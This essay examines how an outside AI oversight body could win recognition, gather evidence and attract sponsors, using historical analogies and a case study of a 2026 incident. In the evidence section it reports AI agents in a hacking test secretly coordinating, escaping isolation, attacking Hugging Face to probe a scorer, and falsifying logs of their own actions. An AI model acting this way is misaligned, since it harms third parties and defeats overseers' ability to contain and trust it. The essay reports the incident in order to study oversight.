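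The plebeian assembly's resolutions rested at first on a sworn promise among plebeians, and for a long time they did not bind the patricians. The plebeians walked out again more than once. In 287 BC, after the last walkout and two centuries after the promise, the Hortensian law made the resolutions binding on all citizens.

Of the five cases, this is the closest to an uninvited overseer, because the tribunes checked the magistrates rather than replacing them. The plebeians could stop Rome from fighting, but the Panel's supporters can't stop a developer from training models. Only a few groups, such as a developer's own engineers or its largest customers, could make a similar threat.

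The Dáil courts in Ireland gained recognition by settling disputes. Irish republicans won most of Ireland's seats in the British general election of December 1918, stayed away from Westminster and set up their own parliament, Dáil Éireann, in Dublin. No major power recognised their republic. Republicans were already running local arbitration courts when the Dáil decreed a fuller system of civil and criminal courts in June 1920.

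Litigants were the first to recognise the republican courts. The British police had abandoned many rural barracks, people were seizing land, and the courts gave quick decisions that republican volunteers would enforce. Even some landlords who opposed independence used them, because they protected property. Confidence in the courts does not explain all of this use, since republicans also pressured people to avoid the official courts. Heavy use is therefore evidence of support for the courts, but weaker evidence of their legitimacy, meaning that people thought they had a right to judge them.

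British forces drove the Dáil courts underground later in 1920, but they operated openly again after the truce of July 1921. The treaty that followed gave most of Ireland its own government, which also took over the official courts and did not need two systems. In July 1922, early in the Irish civil war, the new government began to withdraw the Dáil courts' authority after one of their judges took up a republican prisoner's challenge to his detention. A 1923 law set up a commission to wind up the courts' unfinished business and deal with their past judgments.

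So the Dáil courts' own side stopped relying on them once it had won and had an alternative. An AI overseer might likewise lose its supporters if they obtain a new public agency. The Dáil courts had also benefited because the official system had stopped working in parts of the country. The Panel would most easily attract users whose questions nobody else is answering, such as insurers that want a common record of AI accidents.

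### Recognition that arrived before control

France recognised Libya's National Transitional Council as the legitimate representative of the Libyan people on 10 March 2011, before any other country. Opponents of Muammar Gaddafi had formed the council in Benghazi less than two weeks earlier. It held Benghazi and other places in the east, but Gaddafi held the capital and his army was advancing. France's recognition was therefore early by the test of effective control, and by the cruder test of who holds the capital. However, recognising the council as the people's representative did not necessarily mean recognising it as Libya's government.

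A week later the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the air campaign that followed stopped Gaddafi's advance. The rebel council also worked on its reputation. Schlichte and Schneckener note that it pledged that spring to treat prisoners according to the Geneva Conventions. In July the United States and about thirty other governments recognised it as Libya's governing authority, which helped it gain access to Libyan money that foreign governments had frozen. Tripoli fell in August, the council took Libya's seat at the United Nations in September, and Gaddafi died in October.

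The council handed over to an elected congress in 2012, but by 2014 Libya had two rival governments. Recognition came together with the bombing, so no one can say how much it contributed to the victory. It did not give the council control over the many militias that had fought on its side. In the interview *Bridget Coggins on How States Are Born*, Coggins calls the general practice of admitting states before they can govern themselves "social promotion". She suspects that leaders who know outsiders will keep them in place have less reason to govern well, though she says nobody knows the long-term effects.

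Far more governments endorsed Juan Guaidó than had endorsed the Libyan council in its first weeks, but their support helped him much less. On 23 January 2019, as head of Venezuela's elected National Assembly, he declared himself interim president, arguing that Nicolás Maduro's re-election the previous year had been a sham and that the office was therefore vacant. The United States recognised him the same day, and more than fifty governments eventually did.

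Maduro kept the army, the ministries and the oilfields. Guaidó gained power mostly abroad, where he obtained some embassies, Venezuelan state money in American accounts, and influence over Citgo, the state oil company's refining business in the United States. The two sides also fought in London over Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England, and the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that British judges had to accept their government's recognition of Guaidó as president. When Guaidó called on Venezuela's armed forces to abandon Maduro in April 2019, very few did. The European Union stopped calling him interim president in 2021. Maduro still governed from Caracas when Guaidó's fellow opposition legislators voted to dissolve the interim government in December 2022.

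Foreign governments could give Guaidó only what they controlled. He got bank accounts and embassy buildings, but not the Venezuelan army, whose recognition he most needed. The Panel should expect its supporters to have similar limits. An insurer that recognises it can use its findings to set premiums but cannot open a developer's internal records, and fifty universities could endorse it without changing any release decisions.

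### When recognition splits

In April 1378 the cardinals in Rome elected Pope Urban VI while a crowd outside demanded an Italian. Within months most of them had left the city, declared that they had voted out of fear, and elected a fellow cardinal as Clement VII, who settled in Avignon. Charles V of France recognised Clement within two months of his election. Scotland also recognised him, as Castile and Aragon did later, while England, Hungary and most of Germany and Italy stayed with Urban. Kings often chose whichever pope their enemies did not recognise. Both popes appointed bishops, heard appeals and collected taxes, so people had little reason to change sides for better service.

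When either of the rival popes died, his cardinals elected a successor. In 1409 cardinals from both camps met at Pisa, declared both popes deposed and elected a new one. Kingdoms still supported the two earlier claimants, who refused to step down, so the Church then had three rival popes.

The Council of Constance, which opened in 1414 under pressure from the German king Sigismund, ended the papal schism that the Council of Pisa had failed to end. It deposed the Pisan claimant, John XXIII, in 1415. The Roman claimant, Gregory XII, resigned the same year, after the council let him formally summon it himself. Benedict XIII, the claimant from Avignon, would not resign, so Sigismund negotiated with the Spanish kingdoms until they abandoned him. The council deposed Benedict in July 1417 and elected Martin V in November. Benedict kept claiming to be pope from a castle on the Spanish coast until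 he died, but few people still recognized him.

A split like this would suit frontier developers. If some insurers relied on the Panel and others on a more lenient rival, a developer could deal with the lenient one and truthfully say it had accepted outside oversight. Gregory's resignation is also a useful precedent, because he gave up his office without admitting that the council had any authority over him before he summoned it. A developer might accept an outside reviewer on similar terms if it could issue the invitation itself.

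### Why one early backer can matter so much

Kings and insurers may be reluctant to back a claimant when no one else does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such choices in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, the advantages and drawbacks of acting depend on how many others act, and a person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, where each new rioter lowers everyone else's risk of arrest, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and the adoption of new technology too.

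Suppose ten organisations, including insurers, pension funds and hospitals, are deciding whether to treat the Panel's findings as ones a developer must answer. Their thresholds, meaning the number of others that must do so first, are 0, 1, 2, up to 9. The organisation with threshold 0 acts alone, the one with threshold 1 follows, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have joined.

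If the second organisation's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first organisation still joins, but all the others need at least two earlier supporters and there is only one. The Panel ends up with one supporter instead of ten, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

One early backer can undo this. Suppose a foundation outside the original ten endorses the Panel without waiting for anyone. There are now two supporters, so both organisations with threshold 2 join, making four. Those with thresholds 3 and 4 follow, then 5 and 6, then 7 and 8, and finally 9. If the foundation had waited for three supporters, it would never have endorsed the Panel.

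Granovetter expressed the process as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Joining stops when F(r) = r. In the altered group of ten without the foundation, 10 percent have joined and only 10 percent have thresholds of 10 percent or lower, so no one else joins.

His example had 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, and changing one threshold from 1 to 2 reduced the riot from 100 people to one. Less regular thresholds can be just as sensitive. When he gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25, about six rioted if the standard deviation was just below 12.2, and nearly everyone rioted if it was just above. He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does. The number of supporters alone therefore doesn't show how close an overseer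 is to wide recognition, since one with a single supporter may be one endorsement away or nowhere near it.

Some backers also count for more than others. Granovetter considered a person with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd of 100 where 48 people were rioting. If the person knew 20 of the 100, 15 of those friends had joined, and friends counted double, the person would see 52.5 percent of the crowd as rioting and would join. In the altered group of ten, if the first supporter is prominent enough to count as two, the organisations with a threshold of 2 join and the rest follow. The strong states in Coggins's research have this kind of weight because other governments use them as a guide.

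Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, questioned the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. They gave each person a probability of joining that rose steeply around the threshold, so that people sometimes joined too early, held back or dropped out. A little of this randomness made a cascade less likely to fail because of a single gap in the thresholds, and it could even start a cascade where nobody had a threshold of zero. These effects grew with the size of the group. They would help the Panel less, because its important audiences may be only a dozen institutions, whose lawyers and committees make random decisions less likely.

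Conditional commitments can avoid the need for someone to go first. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding limits on training and release should, like some treaties, take effect only when a set number of laboratories have signed. Insurers could similarly promise to require the Panel's reports once nine others had made the same promise, if competition law allowed it.

The model leaves out why a backer joined, which can matter. In the interview, Coggins says Vanuatu and Tuvalu reportedly took money to recognise South Ossetia, a region that broke away from Georgia. By 2014 both had established relations with Georgia instead, reportedly after it promised them aid. Other governments had little reason to follow such supporters. The model also assumes that everyone responds to the same count of backers. More than fifty governments backed Guaidó, but Venezuelan officers were deciding on other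 grounds.

### Where the comparison with companies fails

A rebel government has effective control of the territory it claims when it has soldiers, police and tax collectors there. An overseer claims a function rather than a territory, so the nearest equivalent would be the ability to examine a developer's models and records. The Panel cannot lawfully take these by force as rebels take a town, so a body that the developer excludes would almost never pass a test of effective control.

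The Panel also doesn't want to run the company, so an insurer can rely on its reports and go on selling policies to the developer. A foreign government that recognises a rebel council usually has to break with the old government. Recognising the Panel is therefore easier, and no equivalent of the rule against premature recognition prevents it. But the recognition is also weaker, because a developer can lose the argument with the Panel and still release its next model on schedule, whereas Gaddafi could not ignore a rival for his own office. Several overseers can exist side by side for years without anyone having to choose between them.

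Governments with separatists at home avoid encouraging separatists elsewhere for fear of setting a precedent. Most insurers and hospitals have no such worry about an overseer of AI developers, but some gatekeepers do. Google, for example, sells computing power and also builds frontier models, so it would have reason to hesitate before helping any outsider gain authority over a competitor.

Finally, legislatures and courts can impose an overseer on a developer, but most states have no comparable authority over them. In this respect, a trade union seeking recognition from an employer is a closer parallel than a rebel army. Rebels who hold a region can also tax it, while most overseers need a sponsor. The Libyan council controlled Benghazi before France recognised it. Before anyone recognises the Panel, it can instead build a record of findings that turned out to be right, though it would have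 to do so without the developer's help.

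## How an overseer can gather evidence without the developer's cooperation

To build such a record, the Incident Panel can add published safety documents and incident reports to its court filings, interviews and tests of released models. It can also record which questions a developer refuses to answer. These sources reveal a good deal about released models but much less about what goes on inside a company, where the Hugging Face incident began.

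### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software repository. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

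An organisation that a model has harmed can be a very useful source, because it has its own logs and can publish them without the developer's permission. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent in its systems, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. But Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems. It could not see the agents' message board, or know that an OpenAI team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, as Jackson and Ford (2026) later reported in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

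Testing OpenAI's products would not have warned an outsider. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from the three researchers OpenAI invited in, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI planned for two days of work on its premises and eventually allowed six. It chose which dates they could examine, could redact anything non-public, and never let them use the unreleased model. The researchers had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on AI models to analyse them. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that these models were "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

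Wijk and colleagues also admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The Incident Panel would not have this worry because it would not depend on invitations, but it would also have no access to transcripts.

### The UN panel's brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no power over OpenAI, but it gave its own verdict on the OpenAI incident on 21 September. The UN General Assembly set up the panel of 40 experts in August 2025 to assess the evidence about AI. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* concludes that stopping this incident does not demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable agents. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together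 in 2026*, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said the incident combined three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

The brief, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length, finds failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. It reviews practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but makes no recommendations. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

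The UN panel seems to have had only indirect help from the companies. It lists its evidence as disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. Neither its summary nor its press release mentions interviews it conducted or internal documents it obtained. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, afterwards encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage further.

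The UN panel therefore contributed interpretation and its members' authority more than new facts. The Incident Panel could do the same with other people's evidence, but its conclusions would have the same gaps as that evidence, and OpenAI decided where many of those gaps were.

### Testing models from outside

A tester with an ordinary customer account can prove that a released model is able to do something dangerous. If the tester gets the model to write a working cyberattack, other people can repeat the test, so the developer's opinion of the tester hardly matters.

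It is much harder to show that a model is safe than to show that it is unsafe. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests of some kind and the model handles them all properly. When n independent trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, which here is one in a thousand. If customers make a million such requests a day, the model could still mishandle up to a thousand of them. Attackers do not choose their requests at random, so their success rate could be much higher. The developer can also change the model or its filters soon after the test, which could make the results out of date.

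A safety group that crashes a car bought from a dealer at least knows that other customers drive the same car, but someone who tests a public AI model learns little about the models its developer uses internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that auditors should examine whole organisations, since a model can cause harm even if the developer never offers it to customers.

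The Incident Panel also cannot lawfully check how well a company guards a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by trying to steal them. Testing the model cannot reveal how the company made its decisions either, because the same model might reach customers after a careful review or after an executive overruled the safety staff.

### Documents, lawsuits and former staff

Published safety documents are good evidence of what a company has promised. An outsider with no access to the company can compare old and new versions and show that a promise has become weaker. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, public documents rarely give the precise conditions of an evaluation, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

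Lawsuits can bring out internal documents and sworn testimony. In October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had written a 52-page memo to its independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Testing OpenAI's models would not have uncovered the memo. But Musk's lawyers asked the questions that suited his case, and an overseer that is not a party can read only what the court makes public. A complaint is much weaker evidence than testimony because it contains allegations that the plaintiff has yet to prove, as in California's suit over the Hugging Face breach.

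Public databases of incidents mostly collect what journalists have reported. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs one. Its entry on the breach, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), has an AI-generated description based on news coverage. Such databases help people find cases and spot patterns, but their totals depend on how much companies disclose.

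METR found 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, but four developers had given METR extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company that reports no incidents could look safer in a public database than one that reports all of its incidents.

Former employees can describe internal decisions and say which documents exist. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares unless they agreed not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about this. Vox then published company documents that had his signature and contained such provisions, and OpenAI dropped the practice.

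Few former employees offer evidence specific enough to check. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026, he said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". He was well placed to hold an opinion, but the Incident Panel could not check that claim the way it could check whether a named manager had cancelled a test on a given date. Former staff also know only part of what went on, their knowledge soon goes out of date, and confidentiality agreements may deter them from talking.

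### Grading companies on what they disclose

The Future of Life Institute combines many of these sources in its *AI Safety Index*, a report card published about twice a year. For the fourth edition (2026), its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators include benchmark scores, outside testing before release, whistleblowing policies and the handling of serious incidents. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey.

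Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies. Each graded only the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

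| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

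The Index is most convincing on questions that documents can settle. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on this finding and took it as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

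The grades are harder to interpret. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It does not grade companies' spending on protecting their models' weights because they rarely disclose it.

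Every company that answered the survey scored higher than every company that did not, though Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. More responsible companies may be more willing to answer. But answering also gives the graders more favourable evidence, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a secretive company with good practices would score badly.

Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be controlled. A developer that disagrees with the Institute's politics can fairly object to this indicator, but it is one of 37 and can hardly explain an F.

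### An inquiry that could not enter the country

In March 2013 the UN Human Rights Council set up a commission of inquiry into abuses in North Korea, led by the retired Australian judge Michael Kirby. North Korea rejected the inquiry and refused it entry, so the commission held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, where more than 80 witnesses and experts testified. It also conducted over 240 confidential interviews and used satellite images to check what former prisoners and guards said about the prison camps.

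The commission adopted a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's standard of proof. In its February 2014 report, it concluded that North Korea had committed crimes against humanity. Before publishing, Kirby sent the findings to the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, and invited him to respond. North Korea had called the witnesses liars, but that September it published a human rights report of its own. In December the General Assembly urged the Security Council to consider referring the matter to the International Criminal Court. The Council discussed North Korea but never made the referral.

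In January 2015 the best-known witness, Shin Dong-hyuk, admitted that parts of his life story were wrong, including where and when some events had happened. North Korea said this discredited the whole inquiry. Kirby replied that Shin was one witness among hundreds and that the findings did not depend on him. Such an admission would have seriously damaged an inquiry that relied on a single witness.

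Like the commission on North Korea, the Incident Panel could interview many people separately, look for physical or documentary evidence to support their accounts, state its standard of proof, and show the developer its findings before publication. But it would have fewer potential witnesses. Some 26,000 North Koreans had reached the South by 2014, whereas only a handful of people may know why a laboratory approved a particular training run, and many of them still work there or own shares in the company. The commission also had a mandate from governments, which the Incident Panel lacks.

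### From a disabled account to a legal right

An overseer can also gather evidence from users. In 2020, researchers at New York University launched the Ad Observatory, a project to study political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it showed them each ad. Facebook's existing public archive of political ads left out much of the information about how advertisers targeted people.

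Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, as its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required. A senior commission official replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest.

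Facebook could hinder the researchers by closing their accounts because they depended on its products for much of their evidence. A developer could do the same to people who test its chatbot. The Incident Panel could ask volunteers to donate their chatbot conversations, which would be harder for the developer to stop. These conversations would show how released models treat real people, though the volunteers might not be typical users.

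European law has since given researchers a right to platform data that does not depend on the platform's goodwill. The European Commission had already proposed such a right when Facebook disabled the accounts, and the episode gave supporters a clear example of the problem. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualifying researchers, including some at nonprofits, collect publicly accessible data. Academics whom a national regulator has vetted can also obtain internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. These academics must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

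Enforcement was slow. The procedure for obtaining internal data opened only in October 2025. That month the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December 2025, more than five years after Facebook's first letter to the New York researchers, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

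Article 40 would help the Incident Panel less than it helps social media researchers. It covers an AI developer only if one of its services counts as a very large platform or search engine, and only for that service's risks to people in the EU. It would not have given the panel access to the records of an unreleased model in a hacking test.

### Using a refusal as evidence

A developer's refusal to answer a question can be evidence of carelessness, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often careful developers also refuse. Suppose half of all developers are careless about some risk, and 90 percent of those refuse to discuss it. If 60 percent of the careful developers also refuse, on their lawyers' advice, a refusal raises the probability that a developer is careless only from 50 to 60 percent. If just 10 percent of the careful developers refuse, the probability rises to 90 percent.

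An overseer should put the same question to every developer, because confidentiality is a less convincing reason for silence when several rivals with similar secrets have answered. xAI did not answer the latest Future of Life Institute survey, although it had answered the previous one and four American competitors answered this one. Outsiders can therefore infer more from its silence, though there might still be an innocent explanation.

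Apollo Research, an invited evaluator, has negotiated something similar with OpenAI. It cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But under terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would build a whole institution around answers and refusals. They want every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no to a decision, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? They would accept an answer only if it contained four things:

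- a named person with authority over the decision, not a committee or a job title;
- the date when the arrangement began or will begin;
- a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a power to stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

"We take safety extremely seriously" would fail all four requirements. An admission that the company has never stopped anything could pass the fourth.

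A small independent body of five to seven members would judge the answers. No member could come from a laboratory or investment fund under judgement, and no contributor could supply more than 20 percent of the body's money. It would publish each answer, its reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and a register of who had not answered. Developers would see the judgements before publication, and the body would print their replies unchanged. It would not inspect models or certify that they were safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for this kind of decision review, expect most developers to offer fluent statements that nobody can check, which the body would list as non-answers.

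A developer could still give a precise but false answer, and a body that only reads answers might not notice. But other people can disprove precise claims more easily than vague ones. If a company said that a named executive had stopped two training runs in March, a former employee could contradict it and a court could ask for the records.

The funding is a more serious weakness. A levy on participating laboratories and investors would fund the body, which would dissolve if none joined within two years. Developers could therefore leave it without money by all refusing to join, unless some investors were willing to pay.

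## What outside sponsors give an overseer, and what they cost it

An overseer funded by a levy on developers can run out of money if they refuse to pay, so an uninvited overseer usually looks for a sponsor outside the industry. A sponsor can provide money, reputation, legal protection or bargaining power, but few sponsors have all four. A charitable foundation could pay the Incident Panel's salaries and legal bills, but it could not make the Panel's testing lawful. Nor could it create the "safe harbors" for good-faith auditors that Brundage and colleagues want from policymakers and developers. Most foundations also add little bargaining power, because developers need nothing from them. Juan Guaidó's foreign backers were similarly limited, since they could give him embassies but could not give him an army.

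### Sponsors that cannot give orders

Governments and international organisations often sponsor bodies they do not control. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues call this orchestration in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (2015). An orchestrator and an intermediary share a goal, and the orchestrator enlists the intermediary to influence a third party in pursuit of it. The intermediary is free to refuse.

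Orchestration differs from delegation, in which a government grants authority to an agent, monitors it and can take the authority back. An orchestrator has no such power, so it looks for an intermediary, a body that already has roughly the same goals. It then offers material support, such as money, and "ideational" support, such as guidance, formal approval or political endorsement. It can gain some influence by attaching conditions to this support, but the intermediary can end the arrangement. Many real arrangements fall between delegation and orchestration.

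Orchestration tends to fail because the intermediary is willing but lacks the ability, whereas delegation tends to fail because a capable agent is unwilling. In Kosovo after the war, foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation backed multi-ethnic groups that shared their aim. People on every side of the conflict despised these groups for refusing to take sides. The donors could have made them more popular only by encouraging them to take sides, which would have defeated the purpose.

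Successful support can also reduce a sponsor's influence. European governments helped their national banks grow during the 1990s and 2000s, and many of the banks later lobbied to replace national supervision with European supervision. An overseer that outgrows its sponsor might similarly stop listening to it, though the public might welcome that.

Orchestration suits governments that lack power over a company or expect opponents to block a new law. The World Health Organization used it when some member states wanted to keep control of reports of disease outbreaks. It built networks that gathered reports over the internet, and the states ratified these networks after they helped against the SARS epidemic. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models under voluntary agreements, is in a similar position when it helps fund METR.

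Sponsoring an intermediary weakens accountability. Voters can remove a government, but the government cannot command the intermediary and may use it to pursue goals outside the government's own mandate. Abbott and colleagues reply that voters' control over delegated agents is often fictitious too, and that the realistic alternative to orchestration may be no governance at all. They also warn that orchestration often fails when a task exposes the intermediary to heavy losses. In the best-documented fight between a company and an overseer it rejected, the sponsors suffered the heaviest early losses.

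### How the Worker Rights Consortium got its sponsors

American universities license their names and logos to clothing companies, including Nike. In the 1990s, students began campaigning against the sweatshops that made some of this clothing, and many universities adopted codes of conduct for their licensees. The campaign group United Students Against Sweatshops then designed the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) to enforce the codes, in consultation with workers and human rights groups. The WRC's founding text called it an alternative to "company-controlled monitoring". It held its first meeting in April 2000.

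Nike preferred the Fair Labor Association (FLA), which grew out of a partnership of manufacturers, universities and campaigners that the White House started in 1996. The US government supported the FLA much as an orchestrator would. The University of Oregon Senate's *Final Report* (2001) quotes an economist saying that the State Department had given the FLA almost $1 million and that the Labor Department had compiled 300 pages on wages and conditions in 36 countries to help it.

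The two bodies treated companies differently. Romano (2000), writing in Oregon's student newspaper, reported that industry representatives held six of the FLA's 14 board seats, that companies could pick their own monitors, and that factories knew in advance when monitors would visit. The WRC gave companies no board seats and planned to investigate selected factories and interview workers away from their managers.

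The University of Oregon joined the WRC on 12 April 2000. Twelve days later Phil Knight, Nike's chief executive and an Oregon graduate, announced that he would stop donating to the university. He had already given it $50 million and reportedly pledged another $30 million to expand its football stadium. Knight complained that the WRC had no protocols, no independence and no role for the companies it monitored. He also argued that no university could meet the WRC's living-wage standard for its own food service workers, groundskeepers, clerical staff or teaching assistants. The WRC was only weeks old, so his complaint about protocols had some merit, and his point about wages was awkward for universities whatever his motives.

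Nike also stopped supplying Brown University's hockey teams and broke off talks with the University of Michigan about a deal worth an estimated $26 million. According to Times Higher Education's *Nike pulls out of colleges* (2000), this made some other universities consider backing away from the WRC.

That October, Oregon's president withheld the university's WRC dues after its lawyer raised legal questions. In February 2001 the state's higher education board forbade its universities to restrict whom they did business with, except on a few grounds such as illegal activity. The university's lawyer concluded that Oregon could not be a full member of either the WRC or the FLA. By September 2001 Knight was supporting the stadium again, according to GlobeSt's *Knight Reinstates Alma Mater's Princely Allowance* (2001). This sequence does not prove that the board acted for Knight's sake, and its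 decision also shut out the FLA, which he favoured. Still, other universities had seen how much money sponsoring the WRC could cost them.

The Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) survived partly because no single university supplied much of its budget. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a member with a licensing programme pays 1 percent of its gross licensing revenue each year, with a minimum of $1,500 and a maximum of $50,000. These fees make up about 65 percent of a budget of roughly $2 million, so no university's fee exceeds about 2.5 percent of the budget. The WRC takes no money from companies or labour unions. Its board has six university administrators, six student campaigners and six representatives of its advisory council of labour and human rights experts.

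The cap limits the harm to the WRC if a member leaves, but it does not protect members such as Oregon, which risked a gift 600 times as large as the highest annual fee under these rules.

### The factory Nike would not open

In October 2015 the WRC heard of a strike at Hansae Vietnam, a factory with nearly 8,500 workers that made university clothing for Nike. The WRC asked to inspect the factory, and Nike refused. Scott Nova, the WRC's director, told universities in *Important Notice Concerning Nike* (2015) that Nike would admit only the FLA and Better Work, a programme run by two international agencies. *Licensees and Factory Access for University Monitors* (Nova 2016) reports that a few months later Nike was telling some universities that the factories decided whom to admit, because they were independent businesses.

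The WRC interviewed workers outside the factory and published a limited report in May 2016. Georgetown University then convened a meeting with Nike. According to *Update on Hansae, Nike, and Factory Access* (Nova, 2016), this resulted in a single inspection alongside the FLA and Nike and did not settle the wider question of access.

After that visit, Nova and Hensler (2016), in *New WRC Report on Hansae Vietnam (Nike)*, listed wage theft, pregnancy discrimination, unsafe spraying of solvents, and workers collapsing from heat and overwork. They pointed out that Nike, Better Work and others had carried out dozens of audits there over more than a decade without identifying the worst abuses. This is the WRC's own account of its success, but Nike acknowledged that the violations were serious, and the FLA supported the extra remedies the WRC wanted.

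Nike still would not promise access to its other factories. In December 2016, students occupied the office of Georgetown's president for 35 hours, and the university agreed not to renew Nike's licence without such a promise. The licence expired at the end of that month. Three campaigners write in *These Georgetown Students Fought Nike—and Won* (Zager, Solis and Adjroud, 2017) that Rutgers had already cut ties with Nike over its labour practices, and that Cornell, the University of California system and several others agreed to drop their licences because of the restrictions on the WRC.

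Nike and the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) reached an agreement in August 2017 as part of a new licence, according to Georgetown University's *Georgetown Advances Workers’ Rights Through New Agreement with Nike* (2017). Under the WRC's *Protocol for WRC Investigations of Nike Supplier Factories* (2017), Nike must use its best efforts to get inspectors into a factory within 15 days of a written request, or 21 in extraordinary circumstances. Those efforts include "all available economic leverage including exit", meaning Nike must be prepared to stop buying from a factory that keeps the WRC out. Inspectors may copy documents and interview workers in private.

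The WRC also agreed to protect Nike's proprietary information, let Nike's staff be present at the factory, and give Nike a detailed summary of its findings before publishing them. In an emergency, it may notify Nike and publish at once. It kept an absolute right to publish its own recommendations when the two sides disagree about how to fix a problem.

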